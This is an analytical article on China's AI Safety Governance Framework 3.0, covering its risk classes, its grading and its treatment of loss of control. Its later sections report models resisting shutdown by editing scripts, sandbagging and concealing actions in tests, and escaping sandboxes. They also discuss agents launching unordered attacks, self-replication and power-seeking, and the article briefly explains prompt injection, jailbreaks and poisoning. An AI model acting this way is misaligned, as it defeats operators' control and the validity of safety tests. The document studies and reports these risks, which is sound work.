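# China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026)

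## What the framework is and who issued it

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* is a Chinese guide to the risks of artificial intelligence and how to manage them. It is guidance, not law. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body, released it on 14 September 2026 in Jinan, Shandong province, at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week. TC260 has issued a new version every September since 2024. In the preface, it explains that this update was due because AI had moved over the past year from "answering questions" to "executing tasks". The volume contains the 48-page Chinese text, followed by an English edition of about 80 pages.

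### The bodies behind it

Cybersecurity Week is both a public-education campaign and a policy event. In *2026年国家网络安全宣传周开幕式在山东济南举行*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, 萧 and 王 (2026) list ten organisers, including the police ministry, the central bank and the All-China Women's Federation. The programme ran from 14 to 20 September and included a job fair and themed days for schools and banks. At the opening ceremony, the organisers also presented both test results for AI tools in cybersecurity and a batch of home webcams with a new security label.

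The formal issuer, TC260, is a committee that the Standardization Administration of China set up, according to Xinhua's report on the first version, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). TC260 ordinarily works on technical standards. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, noted in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that TC260's 2026 work plan made the safety of AI agents one of six priorities in AI safety standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body.

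TC260 worked with other bodies on the framework, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and AI services, guided the drafting. The official release notice on Xinhua's website, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two of the drafting bodies: the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre. It also credits other specialist institutions, research institutes and companies without naming them. The notice does not describe the CAC's guidance, so an outsider cannot tell which passages came from the regulator and which from companies.

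Staff of both named bodies explained the framework on state media that week. In 央广网's broadcast report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical centre said China still lacked routine professional testing for contaminated training data, for back doors in open-source components and for the strength of models' safeguards. Wang said it also needed better tools where AI risks overlap with data security and the protection of personal information. Coming from inside the regulator, these criticisms suggest that at least some of the drafters see the framework as a list of work still to do.

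State media often attribute the framework to the government without mentioning the committee. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credits "the Chinese government" with issuing version 3.0, and Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) used much the same words about version 2.0. Geopolitechs' analysis of version 2.0, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy, with TC260 supplying the technical expertise. This is an outside interpretation, but the list of drafters is consistent with it. Carnegie more cautiously describes version 2.0 as a comprehensive account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks and what to do about them, which seems about right for version 3.0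 too. The framework is good evidence of what the people around the regulator think, but weaker evidence of what the regulator will enforce.

### Three Septembers

TC260 released version 1.0 in Guangzhou on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, each during Cybersecurity Week. According to the introduction to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), TC260 wrote it to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles the Chinese government put forward in 2023. Version 2.0 kept the overall structure of version 1.0 and added principles for grading risks by severity, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

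Version 3.0 again keeps that structure, which Xinhua's notice summarizes as "risk classification, technical response, comprehensive governance." The framework sorts the risks, matches each kind with technical remedies, and then adds what governments, companies and the public should do.

### The parts in order

TC260 begins with five principles, here in the wording of the official English edition:

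1. "Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety." Regulators should tolerate experiment and leave room for mistakes, but act promptly on risks to the public's rights, national security or human survival.
2. "Risk-oriented and agile governance." The strictness of a measure should follow from a risk's grade, which depends on where people use the AI, how capable it is and how widely it has spread.
3. "Integrating technology and management for coordinated response." Model developers, service providers and users each carry duties of their own.
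4. "Promoting openness and cooperation for joint governance and shared benefits." TC260 singles out the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China has promoted, as a place to do this.
5. "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control." AI should always remain under human control, with laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it there.

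In the paragraph above these principles, TC260 calls the innovative development of AI the "first priority" and the prevention of risk the point where governance starts and ends. When these aims conflict, the first principle provides the practical answer. It tolerates experimentation but sets a minimum standard that everyone must meet.

The second chapter, the longest in the Chinese edition at about eleven pages, sorts the risks into three families, which TC260 calls inherent, application and derivative risks. The chapter on technical countermeasures covers the same families in the same order, so a reader worried about poisoned training data, for example, can turn from the description of the risk to the remedy.

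The contents page divides the next chapter, on comprehensive governance, into top-level design, governance capacity, a "regulatory sandbox", management measures and consensus building. The fifth chapter gives practical guidelines for four groups: those who research and develop models and algorithms, those who build and deploy applications, those who operate them and those who use them. In the Chinese edition, the guidance for users takes up about four pages, roughly twice as much as the guidance for model developers. This emphasis on users makes sense for a document released at a public-awareness event.

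The framework ends with three appendices: principles for grading risks, a risk management framework for AI agents, and basic principles for trustworthy AI. Judging by the contents page, the appendix on agents runs to about nine pages in the Chinese text, more than the chapter on technical countermeasures (six) or the one on governance (five). Page counts are a crude measure of emphasis, but Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, also told state television, in an interview excerpted by China Daily, that version 3.0 focuses more on agents because large models have begun to perform tasks by themselves.

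### The vocabulary

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". On the cover of Framework 3.0, it is translated as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. In 2024 Xinhua reported the release of a "security governance framework", while TC260's own English edition of the same document had "Safety" in its title. English-speaking specialists tend to use "safety" for harm that AI does through error or misbehaviour and "security" for threats from attackers and rival states. A Chinese drafter can put both under one heading. TC260's list of the inherent *anquan* risks of AI therefore includes, not far from models that invent facts, the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, which few Western papers on AI safety would count as a safety risk.

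The framework groups risks into three families, each based on a different view of AI. As information technology, AI has flaws and weaknesses in its models, algorithms, data and computing equipment, which create inherent risks. For example, a model may make things up. As a tool, AI can be used maliciously or ineptly, which creates what TC260 calls application risks, such as automated cyberattacks. Because AI imitates and extends human intelligence, it also poses derivative risks. It can disrupt society, the environment, culture and ethics, or even escape human control. The contents page of the English edition translates the Chinese term for this third family as "secondary" in the chapter on risks and "derivative" in the chapter on remedies.

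An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a task by using tools, software and accounts. For example, an agent can log in and book a train, rather than just describe how to book one as a chatbot would. Embodied AI acts in the physical world and includes robots and self-driving vehicles. TC260 puts both under application risks.

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The Chinese text uses the broader term "open-source". Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that many leading Chinese models are open-weight, and that developers have promoted them partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them for defensive work. Unnamed experts cited by Reuters objected that anyone else can adapt them too, with little oversight.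 TC260 identifies problems with both open and closed models. Users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and its maker cannot repair every copy in circulation. With a closed model, the maker alone designs the safeguards, and outsiders have trouble checking them.

Loss of control here mainly means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. TC260 also uses the Chinese word, *shikong* (失控), for a single robot that goes astray in a warehouse fleet and for an agent that misbehaves. The word appears again in the fifth principle, which ends with keeping AI as a whole under human control. A Chinese official who warns of *shikong* may therefore be talking about a malfunction or about the fate of humanity, and readers can tell which only from the context.

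The framework uses "sandbox" in two nearly opposite senses. A test sandbox is an isolated computing environment where engineers can try out a model without it affecting the outside world. The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed one at the British AI Security Institute in August 2026. TC260 uses this sense in a box on autonomous cyberattacks, which describes what can happen when "sandbox isolation" is too weak. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company may test a product under relaxed rules. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies used this sense when he told 央广网 that sandbox supervision gives AI innovation room to make and correct mistakes. The framework's opening principle and its chapter on governance also use the word in this sense.

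### The days around the release

The framework came out in a crowded week.

- 12 September 2026: Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development.
- 13 September: Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in a government outlet that advanced American models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure.
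- 14 September: TC260 released Framework 3.0 in Jinan.

The dates make it very unlikely that the framework was a response to the essay. TC260 had published both earlier versions during Cybersecurity Week, and a weekend is too short to draft 48 pages with several institutions and translate them.

The press still linked the framework to American concerns about AI. A Reuters story in The Straits Times on the day of the release mentioned Anthropic's warnings alongside the passages on loss of control in the 2024 and 2025 versions. On Chinese state television, Wen's interviewer moved from the new framework to the American call for a slowdown, according to the transcript in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). China and the United States were due to hold talks later that month, with AI policy high on the agenda. The 23 September issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* linked the framework to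 those talks in its headline, "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump".

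## The text: how it classifies and grades AI risks

TC260's list of risks begins with those inherent in the technology, then covers harm in use and effects on society. The first entry is a model that makes things up. There are 17 inherent risks: four on models, three on algorithms, seven on data, and three on computing equipment and the software around it.

### Models and algorithms

Hallucination is when a model makes things up. A lawyer who asks for precedents, for example, might get a court case that never happened. TC260 treats this as a limit of the method. A model has to fit a complicated world using finite data, and its decisions rest on statistics, so nobody can make them absolutely reliable. The entry also covers answers that depart from the user's own material, such as a contract summary that includes a clause the contract lacks.

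A model's safety mechanisms are unreliable when alignment training has not instilled the rules well enough. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a poison, then explain it when the same user claims to be writing a novel.

Injected instructions come from outside the model. For example, a job applicant might add a line in white type telling a company's AI screening system to recommend him. TC260 puts this in the same entry as adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model misreads them), tampering with a model's weights and planting back doors. TC260 is concerned that such attacks will get a model past its guardrails and make it produce "illegal information". In China this includes banned political content as well as, say, instructions for fraud, so the entry is partly about censorship. The remaining entry on models, unexpected behaviour, covers systems that break rules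 or deceive their testers, which is a step towards loss of control.

The algorithm entries cover risks familiar from Western debates about AI ethics. A bank may be unable to tell a customer why its software turned down a loan. TC260's concern is partly practical, because engineers who cannot follow a system's reasoning cannot quickly correct an error or work out who is responsible for it. A hiring tool may rate women lower because its designers chose the wrong features to count, or because it learned from a company that had mostly hired men. A system that lacks robustness may read road signs well in daylight but fail in fog, or when a vandal puts a sticker on the sign.

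### Closed and open models

The entry on safety mechanisms also compares closed and open models. The comparison is politically sensitive because the best-known American companies, unlike many Chinese developers, keep their strongest models closed.

TC260 objects that the safeguards on open models can be removed and that nobody can repair the copies. Its objections to closed models are that outsiders have difficulty checking them, the maker does not fully disclose its safety rules, users cannot adjust those rules, and the safeguards are bad at telling one situation from another. A nurse who asks about a lethal dose of paracetamol needs an answer, but a crude safeguard may treat her like a person in crisis and refuse.

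The framework lists more faults for closed models than for open ones. TC260 does not say which set is worse, but the faults of open models seem more dangerous, at least where misuse is the concern. An overcautious closed model mostly frustrates people with honest questions, whereas a criminal can use an open model without its safeguards for as long as he keeps the file. It is also debatable whether users should be able to adjust safeguards at all, since some users are fraudsters.

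Open and closed models pose different problems for a regulator. If a closed model has a dangerous flaw, its maker can fix it for everyone, whereas the maker of an open model can publish a better version but cannot make anyone switch to it. But a regulator can download an open model and start testing it, while examining a closed one requires the maker's cooperation.

Chinese regulators were aware of this problem before version 3.0. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read version 2.0 as a sign of growing concern about the abuse of open-source models. In the China Daily interview, the law scholar Wen Yuheng said version 3.0 calls for stronger management of the safety of the open-source ecosystem. That call falls short of discouraging open release. Two weeks after the framework came out, Concordia AI asked in a headline whether it was safe for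 China to open-source its best models.

### Data

The framework lists more risks under data than under any other group of inherent risks. Some concern carelessness. Training data may contain falsehoods or prejudice, which the model then learns. A developer may keep no record of where the data came from, and so be unable to show that it had the right to use the data. Staff may also label the data incorrectly. For example, if untrained staff mark harmless shadows on X-rays as tumours, a diagnostic model will learn to make the same mistake.

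Poisoning is deliberate, and TC260 describes it at two stages. An attacker can tamper with the training data and so contaminate the model's weights, or can wait until the model is in use and alter a knowledge base, document store, web page or agent's memory that it draws on. For instance, if someone changed one voltage in an online manual, a repair assistant that uses the manual would pass the error on to electricians. The manufacturer can restore the page in minutes, but fixing poisoned weights may require training the model again.

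Two entries deal with personal information. The first is that developers may collect it improperly, and traces of it remain in a model's parameters, so a user may be able to extract a stranger's phone number by asking repeatedly. The second is that a model can make false statements about people, for example by attributing a crime to someone who only reported on it. TC260 lists this separately from hallucination because it harms the person's rights.

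In its entry on synthetic data, meaning data generated by a machine, TC260 warns that when such data enter training sets unchecked, round after round, errors accumulate and the model may deteriorate. Developers use synthetic data when real examples are scarce or private. But a model tends to produce typical cases and too few rare ones, and the next model learns from that output. Suppose one in 1,000 real patient records describes a certain rare disease, and a model generates such records at half the true rate. If a second model is trained only on the generated records, the disease will appear in one in 2,000 of its training records. If the second model halves the rate again, the figure for a third will be one in 4,000. TC260 adds that people may be able to work back from synthetic data to the originals, so a hospital that uses synthetic records to protect its patients could still expose their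 information.

### Computing equipment and supply chains

AI also depends on chips, data centres and third-party software. A flaw in any of these could let an intruder steal a model's weights, or hijack or interrupt a training run. TC260 also mentions attackers who deliberately use up computing power, and security problems that spread between different kinds of hardware in a shared network. The entry on components covers software libraries and the plugins and "skills" that agents use. For example, a back door in a free library could let an intruder into a small company's systems even if the company's own code has no flaws.

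TC260 follows the engineering risks with an entry on export controls, the only inherent risk it calls prominent. It describes these controls as coercive and accuses "individual countries" of "maliciously" blocking the global AI supply chain. It names no country, but the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

There is a reasonable case for treating a supply cutoff as a safety risk. Security engineers have long sought to protect availability as well as secrecy and accuracy. If a hospital relies on an AI service and the service stops, patients may suffer whether the cause was a power cut, a hacker or a US government decision. A company that cannot buy replacement parts or get software updates is also more exposed to ordinary faults.

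However, the entry fits badly with TC260's own definition of inherent risks as flaws in the technology itself. An export ban is a government decision and does not make a chip defective. The obvious remedies are stockpiles, domestic suppliers and diplomacy, none of which would correct a flaw in a model. The broad meaning of *anquan* leaves room for the entry, but the accusation of malice reads more like a diplomatic statement than a technical finding.

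China proposed new export controls of its own on AI technology in October 2026. Concordia AI devoted a newsletter to them on 29 October, describing them in the headline as "not the end of open weight". TC260 would presumably not call these controls coercive, but a foreign customer who lost access to Chinese technology would face the same shortage that TC260 describes.

### Agents and robots

Application risks take up pages 6 to 12 of the Chinese edition, starting with the risks of AI agents. TC260 divides these into misuse of identity and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. For example, an AI agent that books travel might book the wrong flight because someone has tampered with its booking tool.

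The framework lists robots and other embodied AI next. According to China Daily, Wen told state television that listing agents and embodied AI clearly signals a structural shift in governance. In the internet era, people moved information from the physical world into a virtual one, but now what software does in the virtual world also affects the physical one.

TC260 covers a robot's perception, then its physical actions, then its interactions with people and other robots. Perception can fail because an attacker jams a sensor or fakes a signal, but also because a low sun or a parked lorry hides a cyclist from a self-driving car. When a robot acts on a faulty decision, it can do damage directly. For example, a surgical robot that confuses left and right can injure a patient. TC260 mentions factories, surgery and transport as settings for such failures, and its causes include hallucination in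 the underlying model and hardware failure.

TC260 also sees risks in people's contact with robots that help around the house, keep them company or nurse them. An elderly man may grow attached to a care robot with a friendly face and do whatever it suggests, including buying things from its manufacturer. The robot may also touch him in ways he does not want. If it drops him, there may be no rule for deciding whether the manufacturer, the software company or the nursing home is to blame. TC260 lists this lack of a basis for accountability as a separate risk.

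The last entry on embodied AI covers risks in groups of machines: warehouse fleets, connected cars and roads, swarms of unmanned vehicles, and production lines. A safety test on a single robot would miss most of these risks. For example, one robot that stops in a warehouse aisle is a nuisance, but if the other forty all reroute through the same gap, the warehouse comes to a halt, although each machine has followed its instructions. TC260 also considers attackers who take over one member of a group and faults that spread from machine to machine.

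### Cyberattacks

Under cybersecurity, TC260 considers how AI changes the contest between attackers and defenders. More people can launch attacks, because someone who cannot program can now describe an attack in plain language and have AI carry it out. TC260 adds that attackers may even build and share autonomous cyberweapons.

Defence, meanwhile, is lagging. Much traditional security software relies on fixed rules and samples of known attacks, which stop helping when an attacker uses AI to change a malicious program's appearance for every target. TC260 speaks of a risk of "structural" failure, which suggests that it does not expect defenders to catch up just by updating their rules and samples more often. It also says that the uneven development of AI upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. Whoever has weaker AI will be easier to attack, which is why China is concerned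 about American models.

The framework includes attacks that no person ordered. For example, an agent told to collect last year's sales figures might find them on a server it has no permission to enter, and break in. TC260 describes such an agent as forming the intention to attack by itself and then carrying the attack out, and warns that serious cases could cause widespread incidents without any warning. Police and security teams usually look for an attacker with a motive, but here the only person involved may be an accountant who asked for the figures.

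### Derivative risks

Derivative risks attract the most attention abroad of any family in the framework, because they include AI leaving human control, but they take up the least space. Going by the contents page, they fill about two pages of the Chinese edition, and their technical countermeasures fill about one.

Harm to society or the environment can arise even when every product works as its maker intended. A company may replace its telephone staff with a chatbot that gives excellent answers, and the town still loses 300 jobs. The data centre that runs the chatbot may also strain the local water supply. Derivative risks like these are hard to manage through product testing, because examining a chatbot doesn't reveal the unemployment it will cause, and no single developer can prevent that unemployment. The chapter on countermeasures may be short for this reason, since much of what a government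 could do about these risks, such as retraining workers, is not technical.

### How grading works

Grading is meant to help regulators decide which cases of a listed risk, such as hallucination, deserve their time. TC260's second principle names application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use as grading dimensions, and the Chinese wording leaves room for others. According to the contents page, the grading principles take up three pages in Appendix 1.

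The application scenario includes what depends on the system, and the level of intelligence is roughly how much the system can do by itself. Scale determines how many people a single fault could affect.

The table is the author's own example and uses invented numbers. It compares two systems on TC260's three dimensions but does not assign them official levels.

| | Shop chatbot | Hospital triage system |
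|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Answers questions about deliveries and returns; a mistake costs time or money | Ranks emergency patients by urgency; a mistake can cost a life |
| Level of intelligence | Looks up answers in the shop's documents and takes no action | Weighs symptoms and test results; a nurse can overrule it |
| Scale of use | 50,000 shoppers a month | 3,000 patients a month at one hospital |
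| Author's ranking | Lower | Higher |

Both systems can hallucinate, so they fall into the same risk category. The triage system gets a higher risk grade, even though it serves far fewer people, because a wrong answer about chest pain is much worse than a wrong answer about a parcel. It would be sensible to require a nurse's review and a record of every decision at the hospital, while the shop could manage with occasional checks and a way to reach a human.

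The ranking can change without any change to the underlying model, so a grade that was right at launch may later be wrong. If the shop lets its chatbot issue refunds from the company's bank account, the level of intelligence goes up, and so does the damage that an injected instruction could do. If a province installs the triage system in 200 hospitals, one bad update could affect all of them at once. Wen made a similar point in the China Daily interview, arguing that the strictness of safety measures should follow the risks people identify along the way, rather than a fixed balance between safety and innovation.

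The example was easy because one dimension outweighed the others. It is harder to compare a simple homework helper that has 100 million users with a very capable research agent that has 50 users. The three dimensions conflict here, and the result depends on how much weight each one gets. The second principle doesn't set weights, so two careful officials could follow it and reach opposite conclusions.

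State media outlet 央广网 reported that version 3.0 puts more emphasis than its predecessors on classifying and grading risks and on matching measures to them. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described an assessment system that combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. If grading works the same way, the company that a high grade would burden will usually propose the initial grade.

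### Where the categories overlap

Some risks appear in the classification more than once. TC260 mentions agents' memory in its entry on data poisoning, so that entry covers a false instruction that an attacker plants there, and the agent group covers it too. Plugins appear both among the components in the inherent family and among the tools that agents use. TC260 says in the algorithm entry that bias can come from the algorithm, the content of the data or the labels.

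The case of the agent that broke into a server to get sales figures is even harder to classify. The break-in counts as unexpected model behaviour, which is an inherent risk, and as a self-started cyberattack, which is an application risk. If nobody could stop the agent, it would also be a small case of AI leaving human control, which is a derivative risk. An official counting such incidents would get a different total depending on how they had been filed. Inside a company, the data team and the agent team might each assume that the other was dealing with the problem.

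Some of the overlap reflects how accidents happen. For example, a model hallucinates, a robot acts on the hallucination and hurts someone, and the public loses trust in hospitals that use robots. It is reasonable to consider each stage separately because different people can intervene at different points. Geopolitechs described version 1.0 as a governance "toolbox" rather than hard law, and some overlap is acceptable in a toolbox. The overlaps would cause more trouble if a future law attached duties or fines to the categories.

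Chinese researchers have proposed simpler schemes. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls existing ways of classifying and grading the risks of language models fragmented. It uses only two dimensions, inherent and application risk, and attributes the first to a model's internal complexity and the second to its interaction with the outside world. This would make risks easier to classify, but the 300 lost jobs don't clearly fit either dimension.

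### A list without probabilities

The list would give a regulator little help in deciding where to send a limited number of inspectors. TC260 gives no probability for any of the inherent risks, or for those involving agents, robots and cyberattacks. It gives a few lines each to hallucinations, which happen every day; to an agent causing a widespread cyber incident without warning, which would be rare and possibly disastrous; and to a cut-off of chips, which depends on decisions by foreign governments.

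Grading fills only part of this gap. Scenario and scale mostly measure how bad a failure would be and how many people it would reach, but they don't measure how often the system fails. A triage system that misjudges one patient in 100 could get the same grade on all three dimensions as one that misjudges one in 10,000, if both are used in similar hospitals.

The numbers may not exist yet for some entries. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical centre described gaps in routine testing to 央广网, all of which correspond to entries in the classification, including data poisoning. Without regular tests, an official can know that poisoning is possible but not whether it affects one model in ten or one in a thousand.

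A risk's presence on an official Chinese list is not a reliable sign of its importance. The newsletter AI Safety in China noted that a central-government white paper highlighted the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but mentioned no AI-driven risks in its nuclear, biological and cyber sections. It suggested that this might simply reflect China's wish to draw attention to its leading role in a workshop on AI and chemical safety at the international chemical weapons watchdog. Similar caution applies to TC260's entry on export controls.

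Other schemes more clearly separate listing risks from assessing them. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, in *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), gives a table of risk types and makes assessment a separate step, which the authority for each sector must carry out before it decides on a response. This lets a health regulator, for example, use what it knows about hospitals. Jia and colleagues go further and score the main risks as high, medium or low. They adapt DREAD, a software security method that originally rated a threat by its damage, how easily an attacker can repeat, exploit and discover it, and how many users it affects. The scores are still largely expert opinion, but other experts can dispute a specific score.

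TC260 has begun some of this work outside the framework. In September 2025 it released a guideline for classifying and grading AI incidents, as AI Safety in China reported, and its priorities for 2026 include classifying and grading AI applications. If companies report incidents under the guideline and someone tallies the reports, regulators will be able to see which of the listed risks cause harm most often.

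## The text: loss of human control

Loss of human control over AI is the gravest risk on TC260's list, but a tally of incidents would help least with it because the worst case has never happened. Framework 3.0 discusses loss of control in the preface, in the principles, and under model defects and cyberattacks. Some passages describe what models have done in tests, and others describe dangers that nobody has yet seen.

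The word *shikong* is ambiguous outside the framework too. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS), finds no established definition of the word in Chinese writing on AI and distinguishes two meanings. In the first, a thing stops following set rules or people's wishes. In the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A delivery robot that drives through a red light is out of control only in the first sense if its owner can still switch it off. TC260's concrete examples mostly concern the first sense, while its most serious warnings concern the second.

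### AI that improves AI

In the preface, TC260 says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms learn and optimize by themselves and improve recursively. It calls for attention and vigilance about whether the speed and direction of technical change will exceed what people can foresee and control.

In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building the next generation. Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop a model, and each model cuts the time needed for its successor by a quarter. The second model takes nine months and the fifth less than four. TC260 updates its framework once a year, so at that pace about three generations would appear between editions. These numbers are hypothetical, and development time might not shrink so steadily. For example, a model that writes code ten times faster doesn't shorten a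 training run that takes three months on the available chips.

TC260 says that the trend of recursive self-improvement has already appeared, and leaves open only whether people can keep up with it. By contrast, The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Guardian, calls recursive self-improvement a "hypothetical point" at which AI becomes able to upgrade itself. TC260 offers no evidence for its claim in the preface, and "trend" could cover anything from a model that helps engineers find bugs to one that designs its successor.

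People close to the leadership had encountered the idea well before version 3.0. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at that year's World AI Conference that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. Meanwhile, Chinese companies discuss recursive self-improvement as a goal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

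### Catastrophe and the fifth principle

TC260 briefly addresses catastrophic risks from AI in the paragraph that introduces the principles. It wants people to "actively study" consensus-based norms for dealing with these risks, but it doesn't define a catastrophic risk there or say whose consensus it means. "Study" is also a weak verb, since studying norms doesn't require adopting any.

The wording fits an account of Chinese policy from a few months earlier. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker said that the Chinese government was considering AI safety, both misuse and control, but had not settled on a position. Such a government might well call for research into norms before proposing any.

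The first principle is firmer than in the 2024 version, in which TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds risks to human survival and development. Extinction is therefore, at least formally, among the risks that override the framework's general tolerance for experiment.

Most of the policy is in the fifth principle, on preventing loss of control. TC260 starts with a fairly modest problem, agents whose behaviour goes out of control, which it calls a prominent risk. It then sets out laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which are meant to form one system. It ends by demanding that AI always remain under human control, a phrase Xi Jinping had also used in July.

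For example, a law might require every company that runs agents to keep a working stop control. Suppose monitoring software detects that a purchasing agent has begun to open bank accounts without being asked to. The company warns other users of the same model, and an emergency team blocks the agent's access and cancels the accounts. This would work for an agent that misbehaves slowly and visibly, but less well for one that could edit the monitoring software's records or do all its damage before anyone read the alert.

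China has begun to build some of these parts. The Straits Times reported that joint guidelines from May 2026 call for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Emergency planning for the most advanced systems seems less developed. According to AI Safety in China, a Chinese standards body's guidelines for AI emergency response mention frontier risks, the risks from the most capable models, only briefly. In the week after the framework came out, The News International reported that Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment doubted that either the Chinese or the American government was ready for a real loss-of-control incident.

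### Disobedience as a model defect

The chapter on risks describes loss of control in the most detail. Under the heading of behaviour that departs from expectations, TC260 writes that a model may break rules to complete a task or reach a goal. It may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorization and get around safety protections. It may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse users' instructions.

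TC260 attributes all this to the model's pursuit of its task. The entry does not mention consciousness, malice or a wish to survive, and a model could act this way without any of them. For example, an engineer might ask a model to convert 10,000 files, then tell it to shut down halfway through. If its training rewarded finishing jobs and it can edit the shutdown script, it might change the script so that it can finish converting the files.

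A box beside the entry gives cases that TC260 attributes to industry reports, without naming the models or companies. In the first, individual models that were told to shut down kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script. In the second, models worked out that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or covered up what they had done, to get a more favourable result. A low score can be favourable if, for example, a high score on a hacking test would lead the developer to restrict the model.

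In the third case, models used flaws in the test environment to break out of isolation and enter real outside systems in order to raise their scores. Their goal was trivial, and the people whose systems they entered had nothing to do with the test.

TC260 says that as models become more autonomous, such behaviour may defeat safety constraints, let models avoid human intervention and lead to the abuse of system privileges. It says this threatens people's ability to control a system's operation, their ability to interrupt it, and the validity of safety tests. The threat to tests may be the most troublesome, since people rely on them to check the other two.

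### Attacks that nobody ordered

TC260 returns to the same behaviour under application risks, where it describes agents that start cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task, like the hypothetical agent that broke into a server for sales figures. A second box explains how a fault in a model's reasoning can lead to real actions. Models get better at working with code and planning over many steps, and people then give agents access to networks, programs and files. If the limits on the model's behaviour, the sandbox isolation and the real-time monitoring are all too weak, a strange line of reasoning can lead directly to an operation on a real computer.

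A company can intervene on each of these conditions. A chatbot that concludes "I should get into the payroll server" produces only an alarming sentence, but an agent with the same reasoning and a network connection may break in. Removing the connection prevents the break-in even if nobody understands why the model reasoned as it did.

TC260 adds that advanced models have several times completed multistep attack simulations by themselves, broken through the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks. This sentence combines two kinds of evidence. Only leaving the test environment bears directly on control, because the model has crossed a boundary. Completing a simulated attack shows skill, but the model may simply have done what its testers asked. Readers who treat the two as the same will overestimate how often models have disobeyed.

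### One passage through three versions

The oldest wording, from 2024, is the most dramatic. TC260 placed "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order. In one sentence, it warned that AI might acquire outside resources by itself, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from people. The official English edition says "there is a risk" of this, while the Reuters story in The Straits Times uses the more cautious "could not be ruled out".

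Self-replication is when an AI system makes a working copy of itself without authorization. The system has to obtain its own weights, find a computer with enough suitable chips, install the supporting software and start the copy. The weights are usually the hard part if the model is closed, because the company guards them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the main obstacle is getting access to the chips and paying for them.

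Power-seeking means acquiring resources, access or influence beyond what a task allows. Money, computing power and permissions are useful for nearly any goal, so a system could seek them even if power is not its final goal. For example, an agent that has to keep a website running might give itself an administrator account to make repairs faster. Unless someone removes the account, the agent could also lock out the people who run the site.

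The 2024 list places self-awareness between self-replication and power-seeking, but neither definition requires a machine to be self-aware before it becomes dangerous. A computer worm, for example, copies itself without being aware of anything.

Version 1.0 had only one technical countermeasure for uncontrollable AI, a single line in a table at the back that matches risks with remedies. In it, TC260 called for "high-efficient emergency management and control measures" for AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas that affect public safety and health. A hospital could follow this by preparing to work without its AI, but the line gave no steps for a laboratory whose unreleased model had copied itself to a rented server. Under separate guidance, users in key sectors were to keep AI under human authorization and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods.

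In 2025, according to The Straits Times, TC260 added a step at the start of the scenario, in which AI might undergo a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. If abilities grow steadily, officials can watch for early signs and tighten the rules as they appear. After a sudden leap, tests from three months earlier may no longer show what a model can do.

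Version 2.0 also introduced the principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. The Straits Times cites an expert interpretation on the CAC's website that linked the principle to threats to human survival and referred to a possible "AI breaking loose". Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the shift from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance, China Daily reported. Sheehan and Singer quote an explainer by Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

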